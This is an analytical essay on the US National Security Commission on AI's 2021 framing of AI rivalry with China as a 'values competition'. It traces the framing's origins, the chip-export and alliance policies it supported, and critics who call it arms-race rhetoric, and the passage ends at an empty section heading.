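# The US AI commission's claim that AI rivalry with China is a "values competition"

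## What the commission wrote about China, AI and values

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary federal advisory body, in 2018 to recommend how the United States should develop and use artificial intelligence for national security and defense. The commission delivered its Final Report to Congress and the President in March 2021. According to the report's opening letter, AI competition with China "is also a values competition". The commission meant that the two countries compete over how governments should use AI, and under what rules, as well as over who leads in the technology. Supporters have taken the phrase as a reason for democracies to act together, while critics see it as arms-race rhetoric.

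The commission's mandate came from Section 1051 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019. NSCAI's *Preface* describes a broad mandate, covering basic research, the workforce, ethics and the risks of military use. Members of Congress, the secretary of defense and the secretary of commerce chose the 15 commissioners, according to The Washington Times (2021). Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was the chair, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was the vice chair. NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* also lists academics, former officials, and Safra Catz of Oracle, Andrew Jassy of Amazon and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, whose companies had business interests in the outcome. All 15 commissioners reached consensus on the report.

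NSCAI's *The Final Report* has 16 chapters in two parts. Part I, "Defending America in the AI Era", covers threats, warfare, intelligence and the government's own use of AI. Part II, "Winning the Technology Competition", covers talent, research, microchips, technology protection and alliances. Values come up in both. Part I has a chapter on privacy and civil liberties, and Part II has one on a "favorable international technology order".

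### The paragraph in the letter

In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work use the word "competition" seven times in a paragraph leading up to the phrase "values competition". They want Americans to embrace AI competition because it speeds up innovation. They are happy to "race together with partners" toward goals such as a new vaccine, but they write that "we must win the AI competition that is intensifying strategic competition with China." They call China a peer in many areas of AI and a leader in some applications, and they take seriously its ambition to overtake the United States within a decade.

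Schmidt and Work bring in values only after demanding victory on strategic grounds, namely China's plans, resources and progress. They then write, "The AI competition is also a values competition." The word "also" marks values as a second dimension of the rivalry. They do not argue in the letter that the United States must win *because* its values are better, though a reader could understandably think they do.

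The commission then calls China's domestic use of AI "a chilling precedent" for anyone in the world who cherishes individual liberty. The worry here is that one large state has shown AI can be used this way, and other governments may follow its example even if they don't import Chinese equipment.

Schmidt and Work turn to China's conduct abroad one sentence later, in different terms. They write of AI as a tool of repression and surveillance "at home and, increasingly, abroad", and call this "a powerful counterpoint to how we believe AI should be used". They are drawing a contrast here and make no prediction about what other governments will do.

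The commission called China's own practices a chilling precedent and mentioned its surveillance exports in a separate sentence. These are different claims, and they need different evidence. The claim about China's example could be tested by looking for governments that adopted Chinese practices, whoever sold them the cameras. A claim about exports would require data on sales and on whether the buyers behaved differently afterwards. If most buyers of Chinese systems were already repressive and simply bought what was cheap, the claim about exports would be much weaker, but the claim about example would be largely unaffected.

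The Washington Times shortened the passage differently on March 2, 2021. Its reporter left out "chilling precedent" and described a competition between Chinese "repression and surveillance" and a vision that "cherishes individual liberty". In the letter, those who cherish liberty are people anywhere in the world, presumably including China. The reporter instead set two national visions against each other, a more bipolar picture than Schmidt and Work drew. The reporter also attributed the words to "the final report", which matters less because the letter's two signatories wrote on behalf of a commission that had agreed on the whole report.

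The rest of the paragraph is quoted less often and is more cautious. Schmidt and Work write that the AI future "can be democratic", but that technology has already shown its power to "strengthen authoritarianism abroad and fuel extremism at home". They conclude that nobody should assume future trends will favor democracy. The danger they describe is therefore partly domestic and would remain even if China fell behind.

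Their remedy is to work with other democracies and with companies to build privacy protection into AI technologies and to promote democratic norms for their use. The letter's paragraph on this remedy does not use the verb "win", which recurs through the rest of the letter. The norms are meant to ensure that "democracies can responsibly use AI tools for national security purposes". The letter is based on the belief that a democracy can use many of the same tools as China and remain a different kind of state, and it contains no call for governments to do without them.

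### The longer argument in the introduction

The letter gives no reasons for that belief, but the report's introduction does. The commission had worked them out by January 2021, when it circulated NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021). The draft's table of contents lists no letter from the chairs. The draft introduction doesn't use the phrases "values competition" or "chilling precedent", but it contains the reasoning behind both, which the commission kept in the March version.

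The commissioners tie the stakes of AI to an "enduring contest between authoritarian and democratic political systems and ideologies". But they add that technology itself "does not possess an ideology", and that a society's values are reflected in how people design a system, where they use it and which laws govern its use. Most or all governments will soon have more AI-enabled surveillance, meaning the monitoring of people with tools such as face recognition, biometrics, predictive analytics and the merging of separate databases. As that happens, the commissioners expect states to differ more in the purposes and rules of its use than in the quality of their technology.

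This is the commission's clearest account of what a values competition is about, and it raises a problem for the rest of the report. If states end up with roughly the same tools and differ only in their purposes and rules, a technical lead does not by itself settle anything about values, since a country could lead in AI and govern it badly. The commissioners offer a weak link between leadership and values when they say they want other nations to have "an alternative to embracing China's technology and methods of social control". On this view, leadership matters because leaders have technology to sell, and a country that can buy from democracies need not take its equipment or its methods of control from Beijing. The introduction does not answer the empirical question of whether countries that buy Chinese technology also adopt China's methods.

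The draft's introduction is also more specific about China than the letter, where the phrase "domestic use" is vague. In the introduction, NSCAI names the repression of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in western China, and the monitoring of all citizens. The commissioners write that these practices foreshadow how authoritarian regimes will censor, track people's movements and stifle dissent. The letter is broader, since it doesn't name who would follow China's precedent.

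As for what happens "abroad", the draft contains at least three separate ideas:

- Surveillance systems circulate around the world, and this "creates the prospect of a wider adoption of authoritarian governance".
- Chinese companies that dominate digital platforms in other countries would let Beijing harvest users' data and extend parts of its system of control.
- Beijing can turn the tools it uses on its own citizens against individual foreigners.

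The single word "abroad" in the letter covers all of these. Only the first is about other governments becoming more authoritarian.

The commissioners then acknowledge, in a point missing from the letter, that liberal democracies also use AI for internal security. Citing a 2019 survey by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, they write that more than half of the world's advanced democracies have AI-enabled surveillance systems. In their view, such systems have legitimate uses and are compatible with the rule of law. But in states "edging toward illiberal practices", the same tools could speed up democratic backsliding, the gradual weakening of elections, courts, rights or the press in a country that has been democratic. The United States therefore has to show how a democracy should use AI, not only object to what China does.

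The draft's chapter on civil liberties suggests that the commissioners meant this. They write that face recognition and similar techniques "may be outpacing rules for their proper use" in American law enforcement. Their notes cite a 2020 finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that the customs service's privacy notices about face recognition at airports were not always current or available. The notes also cite tests in which some face recognition systems were much less accurate for women and people of color than for white men. Still, the commissioners insist that American agencies must keep the ability to develop and use these tools.

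The letter contrasts China with "how we believe AI should be used". The introduction makes a better argument. It treats the difference as a matter of degree, concerning limits and oversight, and recognizes that democracies can fail on these too.

In the draft's ninth chapter, on strategy, the commissioners list the achievements of Chinese AI firms, investors and researchers, then write that none of this would trouble them as a security matter if the country were not under "a single-party authoritarian regime" hostile to American interests. In the letter, values are an addition to the strategic rivalry, whereas in this sentence the character of the regime is part of the reason the rivalry exists. If the regime is the problem, no amount of good behavior by Chinese companies would remove it. The two accounts are in tension but not flatly contradictory, since the sentence also mentions interests.

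The meaning of "values" also shifts a little. In the same chapter, the commissioners ask how the country can compete "without compromising U.S. values", citing free markets, individual liberty and limited government. These examples concern how a country organizes its economy, which has little to do with face recognition.

### "Race" and "arms race"

The phrase "arms race" does not appear in the letter, the introduction or the executive summary, but "race" does, in several senses. The letter uses it once, as a verb, for the cooperative contest over things like vaccines. The introduction describes companies and governments as "racing to field" AI, which is ordinary commercial language.

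The executive summary comes closer to what critics have in mind. There NSCAI writes of a "race to research, develop, and deploy AI" that is intensifying the wider competition with China. It also writes that "the race for AI supremacy is not like the space race to the moon". The sentence has the form of a denial, but what it denies is only the likeness to the moon program. That there is a race, and that the prize is supremacy, it takes for granted. (The word had a history with the chair. Graham Allison and Schmidt had published a paper in August 2020 called *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?*, and the draft cites it.)

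In the draft introduction, NSCAI gives a better reason for rejecting the Cold War comparison. The Americans and the Soviets ran separate research programs and traded little, while the United States and China share research projects, supply chains and talent, and cutting most of those ties would hurt the United States. The commissioners still take several of their models from the Cold War. They compare their proposed spending with the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program, and they want a successor to the post-Sputnik education act, because they believe that act helped win the space race.

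Arms-race framing here means describing AI development as a contest between states that one side must win, whether or not the text uses the words "arms race", so a word search can't show that the commission avoided it. "We must win the AI competition" fits that description, and so does the executive summary's closing claim that advances in AI "confer significant first-mover advantages". The values paragraph does not fit it when read alone, and most of the later argument is about whether it can be read that way, given the sentence before it.

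### Where the idea came from

The idea of a contest between digital democracy and digital autocracy predates the commission, whose notes point to one source. The draft says American experts were warning about AI in the service of techno-authoritarianism, the use of digital technology to monitor, censor and control a population without effective legal limits. It cites *Exporting Digital Authoritarianism*, an August 2019 Brookings Institution report by Alina Polyakova and Chris Meserole. In that passage, the commissioners complain that Washington had heard the warnings but had still built no lasting coalition to offer democratic alternatives.

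By the end of 2020 the framing was common in Washington think tanks. *Democracy by Design*, published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in December 2020, opens with "a global contest between democracies and autocracies" on what it calls the digital front. Like the commission's introduction, it also warns of illiberal uses of technology inside the United States and argues that merely resisting authoritarian practice will fail in the long run unless democracies have something better to offer, beginning with privacy. It is hard to say who influenced whom, because CNAS published a month before the commission's draft, but the commission had already issued interim reports in November 2019 and October 2020.

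After the commission ended, a stronger form of the idea continued in the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a successor body that describes itself as having grown out of the NSCAI. The SCSP holds that how well democracies and autocracies use technology will help decide how attractive each system looks to everyone else. If that is right, a technical lead itself counts in favor of the political system behind it, which mostly closes the gap the 2021 report left between winning and values.

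## The case for the framing and the policies it supported

The case for the commission's framing starts from the cost of surveillance. A government that wanted to watch everybody once needed a vast number of watchers. AI can do much of that work for less. The argument then goes like this:

1. Most governments will soon be able to afford mass monitoring, so cost will no longer protect anyone from it.
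2. Laws, courts, elections and a free press will have to do the protecting instead.
3. China has no independent institutions of that kind, and its treatment of the Uyghurs in Xinjiang shows what can follow.
4. Chinese companies sell similar systems abroad, where they can strengthen a repressive government or tempt an elected one.
5. Democracies therefore need to lead in the technology, offer other countries an alternative to Chinese systems, and accept limits on their own use of AI.

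The argument fails without the demand for limits on AI at home. If rules are what separate democratic from authoritarian use of AI, a democracy with weak rules has little to offer except a different supplier of the technology.

NSCAI's chapter on alliances, *A Favorable International Technology Order*, makes more cautious claims about exports than the opening letter does. It describes both tighter repression and democratic backsliding only as a "prospect". It also raises concerns about market share and Chinese leverage over customers, which would matter to Washington even if no buyer became less free.

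### The evidence from Xinjiang

Xinjiang is the best-documented part of the case. The commission's sources include the China Cables, classified Chinese documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019. The documents describe the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a policing system that combines data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and other sources and produces lists of people deemed suspicious. Praying daily, traveling abroad or often using a back door could put someone on a list.

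One of the leaked bulletins covers seven days in June 2017, when the platform produced 24,412 names. Officials put 15,683 of the people it had flagged into internment camps and formally arrested another 706. They could not find some of the rest, and others had died, and someone else was using their identity cards.

The Chinese government called the documents "pure fabrication and fake news". Its London embassy said that the camps were vocational training centers, that trainees could go home regularly, and that no terrorist incident had occurred in Xinjiang in three years. But the leaked manual requires staff to double-lock dormitory doors and prevent escapes, and specialists whom ICIJ consulted judged the documents authentic.

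The files show much less about the AI. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the mobile app that police used with the platform and found that it prompted officers to enter details such as blood type and electricity readings by hand. Nobody outside knew how the algorithm selected suspects. Xinjiang is therefore strong evidence that a state without legal limits will lock people up based on a computer-generated list, but weaker evidence that AI has made mass monitoring cheap, since this system also needed checkpoints, searches and many police.

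Later reporting has added detail about Chinese surveillance, some of which complicates the idea of two rival systems. In September 2025, an Associated Press investigation carried by Fortune (2025) found that American companies had brought "predictive policing" to China. These systems search texts, payments, flights, DNA samples and water use for signs of future crime or protest. Part of the evidence was a database and internal emails that Yael Grauer, a freelance journalist, had obtained from Landasoft, a Chinese surveillance firm. Landasoft's software tracked and graded almost the entire Uyghur population of Xinjiang. According to The Independent, reporters confirmed that the files were genuine by checking phone numbers in them and comparing them with public records.

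Supporters of the framing can reasonably answer that American involvement is a reason for stricter controls. Campaign for Uyghurs (2026), an advocacy group, makes that argument in an April report, which says that American and allied companies have supplied chips, software, investment and cloud computing to the Chinese organizations that build these systems, and that export controls have failed to address cloud services in particular. But coming from a democracy did not by itself make American companies behave differently, which suggests that the values in the "values competition" affect what companies sell only once they are written into law.

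### What the commission wanted done

The commission proposed countering Chinese exports with an Emerging Technology Coalition, a group of allied states that would coordinate technology policy according to democratic norms. Within it, an International Digital Democracy Initiative would align foreign aid and help pay for trustworthy systems in other countries. The funding matters because governments compare prices when they choose a telephone network, and criticizing China's conduct in Xinjiang doesn't make a bid from a democratic country cheaper.

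NSCAI listed seven areas for the coalition to work on. Standards, human rights and the digital democracy initiative follow directly from the values argument. Joint research, data sharing, talent and the protection of inventions would suit almost any alliance against a commercial rival.

The split between values and strategy is clearest in the proposals on chips. NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action* (2021) proposed that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan refuse by default to license exports of advanced lithography equipment to China. These machines print circuits onto silicon, and companies in a handful of allied countries dominate the market. The goal was to stay two generations ahead of China in advanced chips, mainly for military reasons.

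To protect human rights, the commissioners proposed an end-use control, which bars a sale based on how the buyer would use the product. American firms selling high-end AI chips to China would certify that nobody would use them for designated abuses, and would send the Commerce Department a quarterly list of sales.

The commission's January draft cites *China's Surveillance State Sucks Up Data*, a November 2020 New York Times story in which Paul Mozur and Don Clark reported that Intel and Nvidia chips powered a supercomputing center in Urumqi, Xinjiang's capital. The center's computers searched surveillance footage for faces and patterns of behavior. The draft also cites reports that Chinese firms had filed patents for face recognition aimed at Uyghurs. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Final Recommendations from the National Security Commission on AI* (2021) shows that the supercomputer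 was still part of the argument in March.

NSCAI therefore backed something close to a ban for its military goal, but only seller certification for its human rights goal. Its draft stressed that certification "would not constitute a licensing requirement". The commissioners accepted that certification would not stop a determined buyer, but hoped it would deter American firms from knowingly helping such a buyer. They had reasons to be lenient, since most uses of these chips are legitimate and they thought sweeping controls on general-purpose chips could hurt American industry. Still, a seller's certificate offers little protection if the seller doesn't know who will end up with the chips.

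The limits on American agencies have a similar weakness. NSCAI's *Upholding Democratic Values* calls for more transparency, better testing, stronger oversight and a way for people to challenge decisions influenced by AI. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2021) also listed risk assessments and audits among the proposals, and thought they could eventually apply to private companies. But the commission "will not endeavor to draw all of the lines" on what agencies may do. It leaves Congress and the courts to decide, for example, whether the law adequately limits officials who obtain personal data from commercial brokers.

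These are sensible procedures, and Xinjiang had nothing like them. But they concern how agencies should use AI, and they rule out very little. The commission therefore gave a thin account of the difference between democratic and authoritarian use, even though much of its argument depended on that difference.

Despite this framing, the commission recommended only a partial break with China. NSCAI's *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation* calls for "targeted disentanglement" in key sectors, while research and most trade continue. NSCAI's *Technology Protection* notes that 85 to 90 percent of China's top doctoral students at American universities stay in the United States after graduating. The commission also wanted a regular, high-level dialogue with Beijing to cooperate on problems such as climate change and to raise complaints about particular uses of technology.

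### The argument against a weapons ban

Distrust of China and Russia also shaped the commission's position on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person approving each step. NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* opposes a global ban. It argues that commitments from states such as Russia or China "likely would be empty ones", so a treaty would mainly restrain countries that obey international law.

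Two of the commission's reasons for opposing a ban on autonomous weapons did not depend on distrust of Beijing and would apply to any set of countries. States had discussed these weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a definition. They also could not verify compliance without letting foreign inspectors examine the code inside their weapons, which few would allow.

The commissioners were also less consistent about empty promises than the quotation suggests. They wanted the United States to declare that only humans may authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same pledge from Russia and China. They admitted that nobody could verify these pledges, but thought they could still reduce each side's fear of the other. Perhaps they supported the nuclear pledge but not a ban because the pledge only restated American policy, while a ban would have taken away weapons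 that the commission wanted.

*AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* (Klare, 2021) recounts a November 2020 meeting at which outside arms control experts urged the commission to keep humans in charge of nuclear decisions and to support talks with Russia and China. The commission adopted their recommendations in some form. It therefore opposed a ban but was open to narrower agreements, including future limits on specific weapons if states could verify them.

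### Which proposals became policy

Several proposals have counterparts in what the Biden administration and its allies did next.

| Proposal in 2021 | What followed |
|---|---|
| Joint controls on chip-making equipment | The United States issued broad controls in October 2022; Japan and the Netherlands added their own in 2023 |
| Self-certification for AI chip sales | The October 2022 rules required licenses for advanced chips instead |
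| Emerging Technology Coalition | No body with that name or scope; the United States and the European Union set up a Trade and Technology Council in 2021 |
| Safeguards for federal agencies | Biden ordered safeguards in October 2023; Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
| Dialogue with China | American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 |
| Human control over nuclear weapons | The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review affirmed it; Biden and Xi Jinping did so together in November 2024 |

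A policy can resemble the commission's proposals without having been influenced by them, however. The best-documented case of the commission's influence has little to do with China's values. According to the January 2021 draft, Congress acted on an earlier commission recommendation when it created a task force to plan a National AI Research Resource, which would give researchers subsidized computing power.

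The commission's influence on the chip controls of October 2022 is harder to judge. The controls resemble its plan for chip-making equipment, including the focus on chips at 16 nanometers and below. Jason Matheny, one of the commissioners, also worked on technology and national security in the Biden White House in 2021 and 2022. But the US government had been restricting some chip-making equipment since 2019, and in October of that year it put Chinese surveillance companies on a trade blacklist over abuses in Xinjiang. The commission did not introduce these ideas, though it probably gave them more weight.

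The administration also went further than the commission, which had aimed to stay two generations ahead. Three weeks before the controls, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told a conference organized by SCSP, the commission's successor, that a lead of a couple of generations was no longer enough and that the United States needed as large a lead as possible. When the Commerce Department announced the rules, it mentioned human rights abuses, but only after weapons and military decision-making.

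Other Biden officials kept closer to the language of values. At a summit the commission hosted in July 2021, Secretary of State Antony Blinken said democracies had to show what they were for as well as condemn techno-authoritarianism. The commission had made nearly the same point, but Washington think tanks had made it earlier, so the similarity alone doesn't prove that Blinken got it from the commission.

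### How the argument changed

After 2021 some supporters made the contrast starker. SCSP's *Remaking U.S. Global Leadership in the Age of Technology Competition* describes a contest between "open, democratic societies and closed, authoritarian systems". The Krach Institute for Tech Diplomacy (2024) offers only two futures, one in which technology advances freedom and one in which dictators use it to reduce freedom. That leaves out the commission's concession that elected governments can misuse the same tools.

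Daniel Remler, a former State Department official now at CNAS, makes a more careful version of the argument in *Red Lines* (2026). He argues that the greatest risks from Chinese AI come from the political system that controls it. He points out that Chinese law requires companies to help the intelligence services, and that AI systems must "reflect socialist core values".

Remler also disagrees with the commission's claim that technology has no ideology of its own. He argues that language models carry values from their training. Chinese developers now let anyone download powerful models for free, so in his view a foreign user could import Beijing's censorship along with the software. If he is right, leadership in AI affects values more directly than it did when the worry was surveillance cameras. The link is still weak, because users can retrain the models, and a biased chatbot does not give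 a government new powers over its citizens.

Remler criticizes the "AI race" framing. He thinks comparisons between countries make Americans complacent when their lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks. He would rather ask what Chinese systems can already do, such as help with a cyberattack or suppress dissent, whether or not an American system does it better. His report shows that someone can accept most of the values argument without treating AI as a race.

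AI companies also took up the argument. In 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, asked the White House for policies that would help "democratic" AI prevail over the Chinese Communist Party's "authoritarian" AI. That May it launched a program to help other countries build data centers in line with what it called democratic principles. The first partner was the United Arab Emirates, a federation of monarchies, so "democratic" seems to have described OpenAI more than its partner.

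Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, developed the idea into a fuller strategy in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposed an "entente" in which democracies would secure their supply chains, scale up AI quickly and keep advanced chips from their adversaries. They would gain military superiority, then share AI's benefits with countries that supported their efforts to promote democracy. His proposal resembles the commission's coalition but gives military power a much larger role.

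### From values to dominance

The shift toward winning for its own sake began before Donald Trump returned to office. In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* urged Congress to provide funding and contracts for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to quickly reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as people at every mental task.

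Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was titled *Winning the Race*, and he introduced it with a call for unchallenged technological dominance. The plan still addressed values, as the White House told officials to test Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points and wanted American systems to spread among allies. But by June 2026, the Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, all late by Remler's account. He also found that Washington had not sanctioned any Chinese AI developer since 2024.

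Values mattered even less in the decisions on chip sales. In 2021 the commission had worried about American chips in a surveillance center in Urumqi. In August 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue, and in December he approved the much more powerful H200 for 25 percent. Chinese dependence on American chips had become an aim of policy. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had said in July that he wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology.

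Many opponents of selling advanced chips to China also base their case on keeping the US lead in AI. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* calls for a ban on selling the chips to companies based in China, and warns that the United States could otherwise trade away its lead. The older argument about values is still made in Congress. *The CCP's Escalating Assault on Democracy and Human Rights* (2025), from the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP, begins with censorship, surveillance and political prisoners.

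## The case against the framing as arms-race rhetoric

Critics mean two different things when they call the values competition arms-race rhetoric. Some reject the commission's contrast between American and Chinese uses of AI, because they doubt the two differ as much as it claims or think the contrast encourages prejudice. Others accept that a democracy should use AI differently from China, but deny that the United States must therefore win a race. A government could condemn the surveillance in Xinjiang and write strict rules for its own police without caring much who builds the best AI first.

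The commissioners made these positions hard to separate. Robert Work, the vice chair, went further than the letter. He said the report was "not primarily about national defense" and that "at its core, the AI competition is a values competition", according to the website of WestExec Advisors, a consulting firm. If he is right, losing the competition also means losing the values, and anyone who questions the race seems to be questioning democracy.

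### Whether talk of a race helps to create one

In The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race*, published soon after the report, Michael Klare, a scholar of peace and security studies, likened the commission's argument to Cold War claims of a weapons "gap", with China in place of the Soviet Union and AI in place of bombers and missiles. The comparison counts against the commission because the missile gap of the late 1950s did not exist. American politicians demanded more missiles to close it, but by 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the United States was ahead.

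In 2021, NSCAI acknowledged that the leading indexes generally put the United States ahead in AI, and said only that China had a reasonable chance of overtaking it within a decade. But the missile gap was also largely a forecast, and a forecast can justify as much spending as a fact while taking years to check.

Some of Klare's own predictions go well beyond what the commission proposed. He expected research universities to become outposts of the Defense Department, and scholars with even slight connections to China to lose their jobs. The commission wanted Congress to double *non-defense* spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. It also opposed cutting all scientific ties with China, as Klare acknowledged.

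His better point is that the United States might have to become more like China to compete with it. The commissioners thought Beijing had an advantage because it could direct private companies to work for the military. They proposed a digital service academy, a reserve corps of civilian technologists and other ways to bring private expertise into government. They denied wanting "China-style 'military-civil fusion'", Beijing's policy of making civilian technology serve its armed forces. Their proposals did differ from that policy, since Americans could refuse to join. Still, if the competition is about values, the commission needed to explain which Chinese methods the United States would never copy, even if that meant falling behind.

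Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology who has criticized military AI since the 1980s, made a more general argument in an interview that Justin Hendrix published as *AI and National Security* (2021). She said that talk of arms races, and the investments it produces, generate the races, even though people speak of them as occurring naturally. Once officials accept that they are in a race, spending is no longer "a matter of choice, but a matter of necessity", and nobody asks how the two sides might de-escalate. International relations scholars call a related process a security dilemma, in which one state arms itself for protection, its rival feels less safe and arms in turn, and each side's response confirms the other's fears.

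Suchman's best example is the speed of war. In NSCAI's *Final Report*, the commissioners warn that human operators will not be able to keep up with AI-enabled attacks, so that defending against them without AI "is an invitation to disaster". Suchman replied that if automation makes war too fast for people to control, governments could agree to slow it down. The commission instead treated the speed of automated weapons as a reason for more automation. (She also said that "AI" was largely a marketing term for data analysis. That has aged badly, but her argument about arms races doesn't depend on it.)

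*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) applies the idea of a self-fulfilling prophecy to safety standards. During the Cold War, analysts worked out how much risk society would accept from nuclear systems, and their thresholds still shape how engineers evaluate dangerous technologies. Governments have not agreed on comparable thresholds for AI. The nuclear history also weakens the case against arms-race rhetoric, because those standards came out of a real arms race. Safety limits are evidently possible during a rivalry if someone insists on them.

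Defenders of the commission can answer that the rivalry predated it. In 2017, a year before Congress created the commission, the Chinese government announced that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030. Eric Schmidt, the chair, told the commission's meeting on the report that "we have every reason to think that the competition with China will increase", according to VentureBeat. The commission also proposed regular talks with Beijing and wanted most joint research to continue.

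That is a good answer to anyone who thinks American rhetoric started the competition, but a weaker one to Suchman, because each side's rhetoric can worsen a rivalry that already exists. The proposed talks would have done little about that, because slowing the competition was not on their agenda. NSCAI even listed principles for cooperating with competitors among its "prerequisites for winning the AI competition". Its separate proposal for talks on how military AI could destabilize a crisis comes closer to what Suchman wanted.

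### Who stood to gain

If talk of a race makes spending look necessary, it matters who receives the money. Suchman told Hendrix that the commission was not impartial because its members came from technology companies, defense and intelligence agencies, and universities with large Pentagon contracts. Many had an interest in more AI funding. She particularly objected to Schmidt calling the commissioners "a representative team of America".

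Suchman's description is slightly too sweeping, since Mignon Clyburn, for example, had been a federal communications regulator. But no commissioner came from a civil liberties organization. Three of the companies with executives on the commission, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, sell cloud computing, and the commission recommended a national research infrastructure that would include it.

The mixing of public and private interests is unusually visible in NSCAI's *Chinese Tech Landscape Overview* (2019), a slide presentation that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, obtained after suing the commission. The slides name no author, but parts of them appear to come from inside Google, which Schmidt once ran. Two slides refer to "go/" addresses, which Google and some other companies use for internal links. Another warns that people using an Indian payments app can do many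 things online that "never touch Google", and another that competitive threats "won't always look like other search engines".

Somebody seems to have reused a presentation about a company's competitors to brief a national security commission. This shows how easily a company's commercial problem can be mistaken for a national one. It does not prove that Google's interests shaped the recommendations, because it was one presentation among thousands of pages of records and predates the final report by almost two years.

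*US-China AI Race* (2023) describes how companies used the idea of a race to resist antitrust and privacy laws. It was published by the AI Now Institute, a research group that is critical of the technology industry and has Suchman on its advisory board. In 2018 a photographer captured Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a congressional hearing, which included a reply to any proposal to break up Facebook: "break up strengthens Chinese companies". In September 2021 an industry lobby group argued that several antitrust bills would threaten national security. Twelve former senior defense officials then made a similar argument in a letter, and Politico found that all of them had ties to organizations funded by or linked to big technology companies.

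The same argument appeared in debates about privacy. Zuckerberg warned that requiring consent for face recognition could cause American companies to fall behind Chinese competitors, and a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce made a similar case against a federal privacy bill. AI Now points out that China has a growing body of data protection law and Beijing has taken antitrust action against Alibaba and Tencent. China's laws do little to restrain its security services, but they weaken the claim that Chinese companies face no rules.

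Some of these examples predate the commission's report, and all of them concern companies' lobbying. The commission itself was concerned about corporate power. Schmidt and Work worried that only "a few big companies and powerful states" would be able to make the biggest breakthroughs, and in its full report the commission called the industry's concentration a threat to American competitiveness. AI Now credits the commission for this but doubts the remedy, because the shared research resource that the government later planned would probably have to rent its computers from the same big companies.

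AI Now's criticism fits the commission's successor, SCSP, better than the commission itself. SCSP is privately funded and has recommended "non-regulatory approaches to governance" for AI. Schmidt and Ylli Bajraktari, who led the commission's work, went on to lead SCSP.

None of this refutes the commission's argument, because people with a stake in a conclusion can still be right. Anyone can check whether China's police use AI to track Uyghurs or whether allied companies dominate chip-making equipment, and Schmidt's investments don't affect either fact. The commissioners' interests matter more on questions where readers have to rely on their judgment, such as how urgent the competition was or how much money it required. The agreement of all 15 commissioners would be stronger evidence if some of them had stood to lose from the report's recommendations.

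### What democracies do at home

Some of the commission's critics wanted it to take its own values more seriously. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (2021), which advises governments on AI, wrote to Schmidt and Work about the draft on February 26, three days before the final report came out. The center welcomed the draft's references to democratic values and supported the proposed digital democracy initiative. It endorsed the commission's call to counter "illiberal" uses of surveillance technology, but added in a footnote that it also opposed "liberal" uses.

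The serious point behind the footnote's joke is that surveillance doesn't become acceptable just because a democracy does it. According to the center, the United States was the only democratic nation without a comprehensive federal privacy law and a data protection agency. The center ranked 30 countries on their AI policies and put the United States roughly in the middle. The commission had not assessed whether Washington was following the international AI principles it had endorsed. It also did not propose any ban on face surveillance in the United States, although a bill in Congress would have stopped government use of the technology.

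The center also raised the commission's secrecy. EPIC had sued in 2019 for access to the commission's meetings and records. Marc Rotenberg, who signed the center's letter, was leading EPIC at the time, so the two organizations are not entirely independent critics. According to Lawfare, a federal court ruled in December 2019 that the commission had to release existing documents on request, and in June 2020 that it also had to hold open meetings and publish its records. In *EPIC v. AI Commission* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia decided that one body could be subject to both of the laws behind these requirements.

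This was embarrassing for a commission that recommended more transparency about AI. But the case also supports part of the commission's argument. A private group took a government body to court and won, and the commissioners thought this kind of independent check separated democracies from China. The case does undermine any assumption that American officials will follow democratic norms without being forced to.

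One of the slides that EPIC obtained calls mass surveillance "a killer application for deep learning." In business jargon, a killer application is a use so valuable that it creates a market for the underlying technology. The slide is about China, where police contracts supplied much of the early revenue of face recognition companies such as SenseTime and Yitu. Once those contracts had covered the cost of development, the companies could sell the same technology for office entrances and payments. NSCAI did not recommend that the United States copy this. Another slide lists ways Chinese social credit programs could become "draconian", and others correct exaggerated Western reports about them.

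Still, the presentation treats surveillance mainly as a commercial advantage. It suggests that China's investment in surveillance could help it "leap ahead" in image recognition, and that streets full of cameras make good infrastructure for smart cities. It describes American medical AI as "mired" in privacy compliance and regulatory approval. Less than two years later, the commission called China's domestic use of AI a chilling precedent. A practice can be both profitable and chilling, but the slides support the critics' fear that people who think in terms of a race will come to see civil liberties as a handicap.

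The commission's best defense is that it admitted democracies had this problem too and proposed remedies, including a task force on privacy and civil rights. When EPIC (2021) settled its case, it recognized these remedies as key safeguards but complained that the commission had not proposed "any substantive limits on AI use" for Congress to enact.

The commission's executive summary mentions national data protection legislation, one of the things its critics wanted most, but presents it as a defense against foreign adversaries who collect data on Americans. A law written only for that purpose could leave American companies and agencies free to keep collecting the same data. The center's objection therefore remains stronger than most after this reply, though it is an argument for stricter rules at home and does not refute the contrast with China.

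### States and civilizations

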